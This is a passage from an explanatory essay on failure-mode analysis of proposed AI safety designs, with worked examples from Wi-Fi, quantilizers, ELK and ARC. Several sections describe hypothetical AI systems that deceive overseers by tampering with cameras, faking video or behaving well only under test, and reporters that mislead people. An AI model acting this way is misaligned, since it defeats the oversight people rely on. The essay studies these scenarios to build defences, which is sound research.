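# Failure-mode analysis of proposed AI safety architectures: stating where the guarantees stop

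## What a failure-mode analysis of a proposed AI design is

A failure-mode analysis of an AI safety design describes the situations in which the design would not keep people safe, or in which the argument for its safety would not apply. Researchers write one for designs that come with a proof, or a closely reasoned argument, that the system will not cause some stated harm. Even if the argument is correct, the system can still be dangerous, because the argument covers only a simplified description of the world the system has to run in.

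Wi-Fi security had this problem. When a laptop joins a protected network, it and the router agree on a fresh encryption key by exchanging four messages, called the 4-way handshake. In 2005, researchers formally proved that the handshake keeps the key private and lets each side confirm who the other is. In 2017, Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* showed how to break it anyway. The laptop answers message three with message four and installs the key. If an attacker between the two machines blocks message four, the router resends message three and the laptop reinstalls the same key. That resets the counter that numbers its packets, and the encryption is secure only as long as no number repeats under one key. The attacker can then decrypt and replay traffic and, under some encryption schemes, forge it.

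None of this contradicts the 2005 proof, because the key never leaks and the attacker impersonates nobody during the handshake. Vanhoef explains that the proof does not model when a device installs the key, so it does not cover a second installation. Windows and iOS escaped this version of the attack only because they ignored repeats of message three, which the standard required them to accept. A later paper, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, presented the first model detailed enough to detect the flaw, along with a security argument for the repaired protocol.

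### The terms

A *safety architecture* is a design for an AI system whose parts, and the way they fit together, are meant to make the system safe. A *guarantee* is a proved or closely argued claim that, under stated conditions, a particular harm cannot happen or its probability stays below a stated limit. A *condition* is something that must be true of the world, the data, the training or the users for the guarantee to apply. The Wi-Fi guarantee covered private keys and confirmed identities, but users wanted private traffic. Keeping traffic private also required that a device not reinstall a key it was already using, and the proof did not include that condition.

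A *failure mode* is a way in which a design, or one of its parts, can stop providing safety. Here, the failure mode is reinstalling a key that is already in use. A *failure scenario* is a concrete sequence of events that leads from the failure mode to harm. In this case, the attacker blocks message four, waits for the router to resend its last message, and reads the victim's traffic. The distinction is useful because one failure mode can lead to harm by many routes, and a failure mode is very hard to assess if nobody can describe any such route.

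A program with a correct proof can still fail in code the proof doesn't cover or in software the proof assumes works correctly, and one file-compression program had both problems. AI agents wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about the code, and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent then attacked the program with 105 million automated test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the software that runs every Lean program and that every Lean proof assumes works correctly. It also found that a small malicious file could crash the part of the program that reads archive headers, which nobody had proved anything about.

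A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. For advanced AI, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) requires the argument to show that the probability of a catastrophe over a stated period of deployment is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. A *defeater* is a specific doubt that, if correct, would undermine a step of such an argument. For example, "The proof leaves out when devices install keys" would have been a defeater for the argument that Wi-Fi was secure. "Protocols often turn out to have bugs" is too general to be a defeater because it doesn't identify a step that might fail. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after accounting for all the design's protections.

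### Where the method comes from

The name comes from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through a machine part by part, list how each part can fail and trace what the failure does to the whole. The US armed forces published a procedure for it in 1949, and NASA issued its own for the Apollo programme in 1966. The findings are much less useful once the hardware exists. *MIL STD- Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis*, the US military standard as reproduced by the systems-engineering firm PPI, requires engineers to begin "early in the design phase", so that the findings can help evaluate the design and set priorities for correcting it.

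Taking one failure at a time misses accidents that need two things to go wrong together. In a fault tree, a method H. A. Watson developed at Bell Laboratories in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, the engineer starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of events that could produce it. Given a failure rate for each event, the engineer can also calculate the probability of the accident. Early in Apollo, a calculation of this general kind gave unacceptably low odds of getting astronauts to the moon and back. In response, NASA dropped numerical risk analysis and relied on failure mode and effects analysis and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

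Safety cases have a separate, mostly British history. In the nuclear industry they stemmed from a licensing act of 1965, according to Risktec's *Regulatory reform*, and they spread to other hazardous industries after chemical accidents in the 1970s. In 1988 the Piper Alpha disaster, on a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. The official inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, according to Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation. This moved the burden of proof to the operator, which now had to persuade the regulator that its platform was safe.

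Clymer and colleagues combine the two traditions for AI. Their framework for a safety case has six steps modelled on failure mode and effects analysis. Developers define the system and the decision at stake, name the outcomes they must prevent, justify their assumptions about the setting, divide the system into subsystems, assess the risk from each subsystem alone, and then assess the risk from interactions between subsystems.

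### When nobody has built the design yet

That framework is for deciding whether to deploy a system. A proposed architecture is at a much earlier stage, and most of what engineers know about failure comes from things that have failed. Barrell (1992), who ran the UK's offshore safety regulator after Piper Alpha, observed that industry and government often look hard at their existing controls only after a major accident. Engineers also have routine failure records, such as published tables that give the share of relay failures that are failures to trip (55%), spurious trips (26%) and short circuits (19%). An analyst can copy those figures into a worksheet.

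A design on paper has no such table, and some of its parts may exist only as a list of requirements. The Scientist AI, a proposed AI system that makes predictions and has no goals of its own, includes a stage that sorts raw text into established facts and mere claims. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives requirements for this stage but no finished algorithm, so nobody can measure how often it fails. An analyst can still ask what would happen if the stage did not meet its requirements, and how hard those requirements look to meet. An analysis of an unbuilt design therefore examines the conditions of the guarantee the way an analysis of a machine examines its components.

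Failure-mode analysis mostly loses its numerical risk estimates when it is applied to AI. Aviation regulators work towards a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that AI alignment, the work of keeping capable systems' behaviour acceptable to people, cannot calculate risk against such a target because it has no base rates, the systems keep changing, and nobody can list all the ways they might fail. The incomplete list is a particular problem for failure-mode analysis, because analysts cannot add it up into a total risk. Navaie argues that aviation's rule of proportion does carry over, so a safety claim needs stronger evidence the worse and less reversible the possible failure is.

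Analyzing a design on paper also has advantages. The design is easy to change, and if the argument for its safety is public, critics can check that argument without access to a company's model.

### Why safety claims need this more than capability claims

Capability research shows what a system can do, but safety research has to show what it "cannot be made to do", in Navaie's words, which is far harder. One working exploit is enough to show that a model can write exploits. To show that nobody can get it to write one, a researcher has to cover every prompt, user and tool, including those that appear only after release. A benchmark score of 99.9% is a fine result for a capability, but the 0.1% of failures matter more when judging a safety claim.

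The number of trials required limits what testing can show. If a system fails independently with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5% only when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. So to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million trials, testers need about three million trials without a failure. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, they would need three billion hours without a failure, which is over 300,000 years for a single machine.

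Even that assumes the trials resemble later use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without needing its test driver. That record stops being good evidence if human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, in which case more testing of the same sort adds almost no evidence.

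The arithmetic does not apply to a proof, which covers every case in its model at once. This is a large part of the appeal of designs with proofs, at least for people mainly concerned about a rare and irreversible failure. But a deployed system can differ from the model, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show for neural networks in *No Soundness in the Real World*. The leading verification tools prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers. A deployed network rounds its numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which the hardware adds them. The researchers built networks that exploit such details of their hardware and software, and every verifier they tested passed networks whose deployed behaviour fell outside what the verifier had proved. A proof therefore makes it easier to show that failures are absent, but it leaves open whether its conditions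 hold, which is the question a failure-mode analysis takes up.

### Red-teaming and limitations paragraphs

Failure-mode analysis resembles red-teaming, in which testers attack a finished model and try to make it misbehave. Testers find faults that developers can then fix, including some that no reading of the design would have suggested. But if testers find nothing, serious faults may still remain. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated in detail for several months, but users still got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Red-teaming also requires a model to attack, whereas a failure-mode analysis can begin when there is only an argument that the design is safe. It looks for the places where that argument would stop applying. It will not catch a fault that training happens to leave in one particular model, so a design that gets built needs red-teaming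 as well.

The other similar kind of writing is the limitations paragraph that is common near the end of research papers. When Navaie checked ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limits or remaining risks in substance, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. In a separate audit of eight influential papers, none had a structured register of its assumptions, known unknowns and failure modes. Both samples are tiny and one person did most of the scoring, so the figures are only a rough indication of common practice.

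A failure-mode analysis gives readers more to work with than a limitations paragraph does. One such paragraph on the Wi-Fi proof might have read, "Our model does not include the installation of keys." That would have been true but easy to skip. An entry in a failure-mode analysis would also have included questions about what happens if a device installs a key twice, what could cause that, which protection depends on the counter that reinstallation resets, and whether anyone would notice. Somebody following those questions in 2005 would have had a fair chance of finding the attack twelve years early.

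### Three designs and the order of work

Three proposals are argued in enough detail to analyze this way. The Scientist AI predictor, from Bengio and colleagues, estimates how likely statements are to be true, and its training never rewards it for the effects its answers have on the world. Guaranteed Safe AI, from Dalrymple and colleagues, has a verifier check an AI system against a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, using a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world. Debate trains AI systems to argue against each other in front of a judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth.

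The work goes in this order:

1. Write down the guarantee and every condition it needs.
2. Search for scenarios in which a condition fails, or in which harm arrives by a route the guarantee never covered.
3. Judge how much of the guarantee each failure takes away.
4. Have people outside the project look for what the analysis missed.
5. Use the results to tell others what to expect of the design, and to choose what to research next.

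## Writing down the guarantee and the conditions it needs

The first step is to turn "this design is safe" into a sentence of this form:

> If conditions A1 to An hold, the probability of harm H over period T is at most ε.

Engineers who combine separately certified components call a guarantee stated with its conditions an assume-guarantee contract. *Position* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes such contracts for agents built on language models. Each contract states that a component will deliver a given property with a given probability if the agent's surroundings satisfy an assumption. If the assumption is false, the contract gives no reason to expect the agent to behave well, though it still may.

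The total probability of harm therefore has to include the chance that the conditions fail. Suppose the conditions hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and assume the worst case, in which harm is certain whenever they fail. The total is then at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a million and there is a 1% chance that some condition is false, the total could be as high as about 1%. Nearly all of that comes from the doubtful condition, so reducing ε tenfold would barely change it.

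### Choosing the harm, the boundary, the period and the yardstick

Harm is hard to define in general. As a starting point for formal models, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different action would have led to a better one. The choice of default matters. Suppose a medical AI fails to recommend a drug that would have cured a patient. It has harmed the patient if the default is the care a competent doctor would give, but not if the default is no care. Narrow harms are easier to define. "This DNA synthesizer never makes a sequence on this list of pathogens" is precise, though it leaves out every pathogen missing from the list.

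The boundary determines which parts the guarantee covers. A chatbot may refuse dangerous requests only because a separate filter blocks them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats a guarantee that relies on such a filter as a claim about the controls around the model rather than the model itself. The guarantee does not apply if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter.

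Bensalem and colleagues describe a care robot that has to visit three rooms and bring water to residents who need it. One layer of software checks the plan against rules on privacy and rest hours before the robot has looked at anything. The robot could still hit someone in the corridor even if that layer works perfectly, so a guarantee against injury also has to cover the layers that check the surroundings and control the robot's movements. If each of the three layers works with probability 99%, the chance that at least one fails is at most 3%, even if the failures are related, so all three work with probability at least 97%.

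A wider boundary can also make the harm easier to state. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, engineers can define safety for a whole self-driving car even when they can't define what it means for its vision software to classify objects correctly.

A probability of harm means very little without the period it covers. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe according to a model of the world, and at each step the model has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, given that it has been right so far. Dalrymple and colleagues show that the chance of staying safe for *n* steps is then at least (1 − 0.0001)^*n*. For a system that takes one step a minute, this lower bound is 87% after a day and 36% after a week. They suggest approving a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes verification again. This makes each proof easier, but the risk still adds up across renewals.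 It also adds up across copies. If each copy has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a million copies would cause one a year on average.

The last choice is what to define safety relative to. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, the safety score depends on the AI's rule for choosing actions and on a world model, not on the real world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending their approach, accepts this but argues that the model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, a model might allow any temperature below 50 degrees without predicting which one. A proof that covers all those temperatures also applies to the real machine, as long as the real temperature stays below 50.

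A guarantee can also apply only to a best estimate from data. A system that blocks every action with an estimated risk above 1% may follow that rule exactly and still allow a disastrous action if the data made the action look harmless.

### Four kinds of guarantee

A yes-or-no proof establishes that something never happens in the model, for example that two subsystems never run at the same time. Finding such a proof can be very hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it, so nobody has to understand the whole proof to rely on it. The proof does not establish whether the model matches reality, or whether preventing the two subsystems from running at the same time is enough to prevent harm.

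A sound bound sets an upper limit on a probability, such as "there is at most a 1% chance that this subsystem gets hotter than 15°C." Within the model, the true probability cannot exceed this limit, but it may be lower by an unknown amount. A sound bound can therefore be useless, as a limit of 100% is, because no probability can exceed it.

A proof of convergence guarantees that an estimate will approach the right answer as computation or data grows without limit, but it doesn't show how wrong the estimate is today. If a program misbehaves on exactly one of a trillion possible inputs, a tester that tries them all in random order will eventually find the fault, but after a billion tries there is only a 0.1% chance that it has done so. Dalrymple and colleagues accept convergence in their definition of Guaranteed Safe AI. However, on their scale of verifiers from 0 to 10, convergence alone reaches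 level 6 or 7, and they write that strong guarantees need at least level 8, which adds a formula for how much the verifier has left to cover.

Testing can only estimate how often a system breaks a rule. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes simulating an AI system in many randomly generated scenarios and allowing it to act only if, among other things, the share of runs that break a rule is at most ε. If 10,000 runs produce no violations, the estimate is zero, but the true rate in those scenarios could still be about 0.03%. The paper's default method calculates the margin of error by repeatedly resampling the observed runs, so it would give a margin of zero here because there are no violations to resample. The exact methods it lists as alternatives avoid this mistake. With either method, the estimate covers only the scenarios the simulator generates, which may not include the situation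 that causes the harm.

### A worked example: the quantilizer

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from 2016, is simple enough to work through in full. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a topic page on an online forum, describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a design people could build. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Taylor's work in *New paper* (2015), which explains the problem the quantilizer addresses. An AI system that has to make as much money as possible on the stock market might crash the market in the process, because nothing in its goal counts against that.

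A quantilizer starts with a trusted source of actions, such as the trades that human traders make, weighted by how often they make them. It ranks these actions by expected profit, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random in proportion to how often the source would pick it. With *q* = 1, it imitates the traders. As *q* approaches zero, it gets closer to always making the trade with the highest expected profit among those the traders would make.

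Let D(a) be the probability that the source picks action *a*, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. For actions outside the best fraction, Q(a) is zero. The actions inside it have a total probability of *q* under the source, so the quantilizer scales them up to D(a)/*q* to make the total 1. (An action on the borderline gets somewhat less.) So for every action:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/*q*

Now let c(a) be the expected cost of action *a*, which must be zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

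Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/*q* times the source's expected cost. The bound holds even if nobody knows c(a), so it also covers harms the designers never thought of. To apply it to a catastrophe, let c(a) be the probability that action *a* causes one. If an action drawn from the source causes a catastrophe with probability 10^-8 and *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer causes one with probability at most 10^-8/0.01 = 10^-6.

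The full hundredfold increase happens only if every dangerous action is among the most profitable 1%. This is plausible in trading, where market manipulation can pay very well. MIRI adds that no other strategy with the same limit on cost does better at the stated goal. To stay within the limit for every possible cost function, a strategy can't give any action a probability above D(a)/*q*, and it does best by giving that much to the most profitable actions.

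The bound gets much worse when harm depends on a combination of choices. Suppose a catastrophe requires three particular trades, each with an independent probability of about 1 in 464 under the source. The probability of all three is then about 10^-8. If the quantilizer treats each choice separately, it can make each dangerous trade 100 times as likely, so the combination can become 100^3 (a million) times as likely, which raises the bound to 10^-2. If the catastrophe required four trades and still had probability 10^-8 under the source, the bound would reach 1 and be useless.

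One solution is to rank whole three-trade plans and pick from the best 1% of those, which brings the factor back to 100. Another is to be less selective each time. Keeping the total factor at 100 means picking from the best 22% each time over three separate choices, and from the best 95.5% each time over a hundred, which is close to plain imitation.

### The quantilizer's conditions

The bound depends on five conditions.

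1. **The source is as safe as the analyst assumes.** If its true probability of catastrophe is 10^-5, the bound becomes 10^-3. A figure like 10^-8 is too small to establish by testing.
2. **The system has the real source and samples from it correctly.** Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that in practice a quantilizer has only samples from the source and only approximates the right selection. Carey had 380 recorded games of video pinball, and the best 1% of those is fewer than four games. If the approximation sometimes picks an action the source would never pick, there is no limit on the expected cost.
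3. **Hidden benefits don't cancel out hidden costs.** Suppose one in 100 of the traders' choices does $1 million of damage that the profit figure leaves out, and another one in 100 does $1 million of good. On average the traders look harmless. But if the damaging trades are also the most profitable 1%, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does $1 million of damage every time. Counting only the damage makes the bound correct again, but then the source already costs $10,000 per choice. Carey proves that if hidden value has no upper or lower limit, only imitation has a guarantee. A probability of catastrophe can't be negative, so this condition matters only for costs in general.
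4. **The guarantee covers one choice, or a whole plan that the system ranks as one choice.** If each choice does its own separate damage, total expected cost stays within 1/*q* times the source's total. If harm comes from combinations, the factors multiply.
5. **The chosen action doesn't hand control to something more dangerous.** MIRI notes that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to an AI that maximizes profit if the source treats that as bizarre. A source based on people who start such systems every day would give much less protection.

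Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple computer games, using scores that a system could raise without playing as intended. In all three, the quantilizers beat systems trained to maximize those scores. But only one did substantially better than plain imitation, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 in a game about making a one-legged robot hop. Pinball was the only game that met the theorem's condition on hidden value, and there the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Because the hopping game didn't meet that condition, its good result is evidence about that game but can't support the general guarantee.

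Choosing *q* still requires a judgement about how much risk a better result is worth. According to Carey's post *When to use quantilization*, different values of *q* give the best available trade-offs between the stated goal and the guaranteed limit on everything the goal leaves out.

### A template for the scope statement

A scope statement puts all of this in one place. Bengio and colleagues include one in their paper on the Scientist AI predictor. A scope statement for the quantilizer might look like this:

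| Entry | Quantilizer choosing one trade |
|---|---|
| System and boundary | The selection rule, the source and the link to the exchange; no other tools |
| Harm | A fall of more than 20% in the market index within a day, caused by the trade |
| Period | One trade by one copy |
| Limit | Probability of at most 10^-6, with *q* = 0.01 |
| Relative to | The source's true probability of causing this harm, assumed to be at most 10^-8 |
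| Kind of guarantee | Proof for exact selection; only test results for a trained approximation |
| Conditions | The five above, each with its evidence and what happens if it is false |
| Not covered | Harm from combinations of trades, smaller losses, theft of the system |
| When to redo it | New source data, a retrained model, new tools or a new market |

The last entry is easy to forget. Bensalem and colleagues note that when developers update the language model inside an agent, the form of the contract stays the same but the probabilities need new evidence. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies related to safety cases and found that at most 10% connected their claims to monitoring and governance after release.

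A bad scope statement often leaves the harm undefined, as with "severe harm" in a safety case from Google DeepMind. Whoever wrote the statement can then decide after an accident whether the accident counted. If the unit or period is missing, readers can't tell whether "one in a million" means per answer, per year or for the whole time the system is in use. Lee and colleagues also found many claims that a system is no worse than some baseline, without establishing how safe the baseline is. A claim that a system is "at most 100 times as dangerous as human traders" has the same problem until somebody works out how dangerous human traders are.

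Conditions hidden in definitions are harder to spot. Carey writes in the summary that quantilization has a better guarantee than other strategies if, among other things, the demonstrations are "of adequate quality". Formally, this means that the value the stated goal leaves out must not fall below a set level on average across the demonstrations, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the demonstrators were competent. Carey states the definition openly, but a careless author could define a "trusted source" as one that never causes a catastrophe, and then prove that a quantilizer with a trusted source is safe. The proof would be correct, but the whole difficulty would be in finding such a source. An analyst can find these hidden conditions by replacing each technical term in the guarantee with its full definition. Any claim about the world that turns up should go on the list of conditions.

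## Finding the scenarios in which the design fails

Once the conditions are written down, an analyst knows what must be true for the guarantee to apply, but not how a condition could turn out false or what would happen next. To look for answers, the analyst can tell a story that ends in harm, go through the design part by part, or suppose in turn that each condition is false. The first method works even on an idea that is only a paragraph long, the second needs a design with named parts, and the third needs a written argument for safety. A proposal that has both named parts and a written safety argument should get all three searches, because each starts from a different place and is likely to turn up different failures.

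### Telling a failure story

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, described this way of working in 2021. He was looking for a training method that would never produce an AI system that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. The method also had to be competitive, meaning that it should cost little more than ordinary training and produce a system about as capable. His search goes like this:

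1. Propose a training method. A rough idea is enough at first.
2. Tell a story in which the method produces a deceptive system, or one that can't compete. The story has to be consistent with what people know about the world, but it doesn't have to be likely.
3. Add detail wherever the story seems doubtful. For example, say what the system learned, why training would favour that over something harmless, and how it leads to disaster.
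4. If the details contradict each other, look for a version without the contradiction. If there isn't one, drop the story.
5. If the story holds up, change the training method so that the story no longer works, or state an assumption that rules it out. Then go back to step 2.

When Christiano can't think of a story in which a training method fails, he makes the method more concrete, which gives him more places to look for a failure. If every method he can think of fails, he looks for what the stories have in common, in case it amounts to an argument that no method could work.

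His first example is training with human feedback. An AI system learns to predict what its cameras will show if it takes a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for the plan with the best predicted rating. In the failure story, the system understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans would let it gain influence in ways nobody could spot on video and use that influence to tamper with the cameras. A faked video can look better than any real outcome, so the search picks a plan that fakes one.

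Christiano tests the story by adding detail. The system might open a security hole by changing some configuration files, then send a harmless-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. Perhaps its job was to design a computing cluster, and the tampering improved the cluster's benchmark results. None of these details contradicts anything he knows, so the story remains plausible and the training method has to change.

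The next proposal is iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help people evaluate a plan by splitting the question into smaller ones and pointing out consequences that people would miss. In the failure scenario, a system has learned how the world works from a huge amount of video and can predict off-camera events, such as what code a computer is running. Training found this knowledge through a search far bigger than any the system can do while answering a question, and nobody can split that search into pieces for assistants to redo. The assistants therefore can't tell when a plan relies on off-camera events to fake the video. If the developers refuse to use the knowledge, their system loses to competing systems that use it.

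Imitative generalization is meant to fix this. It searches for a model of the world that people can understand, with help, and use to predict the video themselves, rather than accepting any model that predicts well. Christiano describes a case where this could fail, in which the best model describes the world atom by atom. That model would include the atoms of the computer that stores the video, so people could read the predicted video directly from the simulated computer. Facts about how atoms make up people and cameras would complicate the model without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out. People could then predict the video very well without knowing whether someone had hacked the camera.

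This story turned out to contradict itself, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate itself in full detail, which is impossible. But the failure didn't depend on simulating every atom. A system that can't simulate everything has to describe some things in broader terms. Those terms could still be very different from the ones people use, and nothing would lead the search to include a translation. Christiano concluded that the repaired story could probably happen and went back to work on the training method, whereas an analyst who stopped at the contradiction would have dismissed a real problem.

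### The same search as a game

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) divides this work between a builder, who proposes training strategies, and a breaker, who looks for cases in which they fail. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. As in the human-feedback story, people choose among plans by looking at predicted video, and a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The builder therefore wants to train a *reporter*, an addition to the system that uses the system's internal representations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

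The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hoping that it also answers honestly in hard ones. The breaker describes two reporters that would do equally well in this training. One translates the system's knowledge into human terms. The other predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person. Those are exactly the cases where an honest answer matters, and the training data contain none of them.

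In the next round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while a watcher happens to check flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the watcher now scores badly. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an ideal watcher who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter does perfectly in training, then misses an attack based on a fact about transistors no human knows.

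The builder then proposes that AI assistants do science on people's behalf, so that people understand as much as the system does. But ordinary training might find knowledge much more efficiently than any process that also explains it to people, in which case a system trained with similar resources would still know things that people don't. When the builder turns to imitative generalization, the breaker answers that the best model of the world may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

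The game needs a rule about what counts as a failure, or the breaker could win with borderline cases. Christiano and colleagues require the breaker to argue that the system understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The builder may ask for more detail and try to show that the scenario is impossible. An analyst working alone can apply the same rule by writing down what would count as a failure before looking for one.

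ARC then offered prizes to outside builders. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* set a minimum prize of $5,000 for a strategy that survived every counterexample already published, so that the breaker would have to come up with a new one. The top prize was $50,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize, and ARC had a counterexample for each of the main families of proposals.

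One prize-winning idea was to penalize a reporter if its answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. For example, a thief might cover the camera with a screen showing the diamond, doing it faster on each attempt until the screen goes up between two frames of video. A reporter that imitates a human watcher then switches from "stolen" to "safe", even though the theft has barely changed. An honest reporter's answer stays the same, so the penalty seems to favour honesty. ARC's counterexample is a system that stores what it knows as sentences. Adding the word "not" changes such a system only slightly but can represent an enormous change in the world, so the honest reporter would get the bigger penalty.

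The contest is good evidence that people can quickly find flaws in a design without building anything, but it is much weaker evidence about real AI systems. ARC's counterexamples only have to be possible, and nobody estimated how often training would produce a system like the ones they describe.

### Objections to failure stories

Many people find the stories unrealistic because neural networks don't simulate atoms or reason by tidy rules, so a training method might fail in the story and work well in practice. Christiano replies that capable networks will probably do some things that resemble simple reasoning, among much else. He doesn't know of any safety proposal that works because a network is messy, so he expects one that fails in the simple case to fail in the complicated one too. This is a reasonable bet, but the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its approach may completely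 miss strategies that take advantage of how realistic systems are structured.

A failure story can also be too vague to be useful. Nobody fully controls what a system learns, so there could always be some situation the designers didn't think of in which the system does something terrible. That is true of every design, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Christiano treats it as an unfinished story. He asks what the system learned that works in training and fails later, and whether training would really have preferred that to something safer. Sometimes the answer shows that the story can't happen. But he accepts that he can only specify so many details before he has to decide whether a story is plausible, and other researchers have said they couldn't reproduce his judgement. Two careful people could therefore run the same search on the same design and reach different verdicts.

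Some critics think the method leads researchers to work on elaborate schemes to prevent something that may never happen, because each story rules out a simple approach and the next proposal is more complicated. An experiment might have shown that the simple approach was fine. Defenders answer that the builder is free to run that experiment, or to argue that a scenario is too unlikely to matter. They also doubt that tests on today's systems are a good guide to much more capable ones. Both arguments have merit, and which matters more depends on the failure. Testing is better than arguing when a failure would show up in small systems, but a story may be the only warning of a failure that would appear only in systems that can outwit their testers.

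Christiano gave the project a 25 to 50% chance of finding a training method with no plausible failure story. He said this estimate came mostly from intuition, including a sense that the problem had looked far harder ten years earlier. The estimate doesn't cover the practical work of implementing such a method, which he expected to be much greater than the theoretical work.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards an honest reporter or towards clearly understanding why the problem is hard. It has since moved on to a more basic question. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to analyze a network's internal calculations to estimate how often it will do something catastrophic, without waiting for a catastrophe to show up in tests. Researchers would then train the network to lower the estimate.

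Some earlier contest entries tried to recognise dishonest reporters by their resemblance to a model of human behaviour. ARC answered that a reporter could be scrambled so thoroughly that no resemblance would show. A scrambled network would also defeat the new plan, so ARC wants to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms. It does not yet know how to do this in general, and the Alignment Research Center page says its researchers do not fully understand even one non-trivial example of the problem.

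Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the organization about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. The 10% estimate is lower than the 2021 estimate, but the two aren't directly comparable because the new goals include methods that work on real networks.

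### Going part by part

Stories tend to follow whatever the analyst is already worried about. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is slower and duller, but it makes the analyst look at the parts that nobody is worried about. It works best when the parts are distinct and each has a clear job:

1. List every part inside the boundary of the guarantee.
2. For each part, write down what the rest of the system relies on it to do.
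3. List the ways it could fail to do that. It might do nothing, do the wrong thing, do it at the wrong time, or do it twice.
4. Trace what each failure does to the next part, and then to the whole system.
5. Note how anyone would find out, and what would limit the damage.

Engineers record the results on a worksheet with one row for each failure mode. The US military's version also has columns for the phase of operation and for how severe the outcome would be. Here are four rows for the trading quantilizer with *q* = 0.01:

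| Part and its job | Failure mode and cause | Effect on the whole | How to notice | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: proposes trades as often as humans make them | Proposes a trade no human would make, because it learned from too few records | No limit on expected cost | Compare proposals with the records | Reject trades unlike any on record |
| Profit estimate: ranks the trades | Overrates trades that manipulate the market | At most 100 times the source's risk, which the guarantee already allows | Compare predicted and actual profits | The limit on each trade's probability |
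| Random choice: picks one of the best 1% | Picks the top trade every time, because of a software fault | The guarantee no longer applies | Count how often it picks each trade | None |
| Link to the exchange: sends the order once | Sends it again after losing the confirmation | A trade twice the size of the one analyzed | Compare orders with confirmations | The exchange rejects repeated order numbers |

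The quantilizer's guarantee holds however bad the profit ranking is, although the profit estimate looks like the most important part of the system and someone inventing a failure story would probably start there. The whole guarantee depends on the random choice, which looks trivial and which nothing protects. The last row is the same kind of fault as the one that broke Wi-Fi, where a device acted twice on a repeated message.

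A worksheet with one row for each failure mode has no place to record harm caused by interactions between parts. The six-step framework from Clymer and colleagues assesses such harm in its last step.

A search for failures in an AI system must examine how its parts work together. Checking the parts separately, even simple ones, is enough only if they can't combine to do harm. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a neural network. A single neuron can't be deceptive, so someone could inspect the neurons one at a time, find no deception, and declare the network honest, even though any deception would lie in how the neurons work together.

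### Harm when no part has failed

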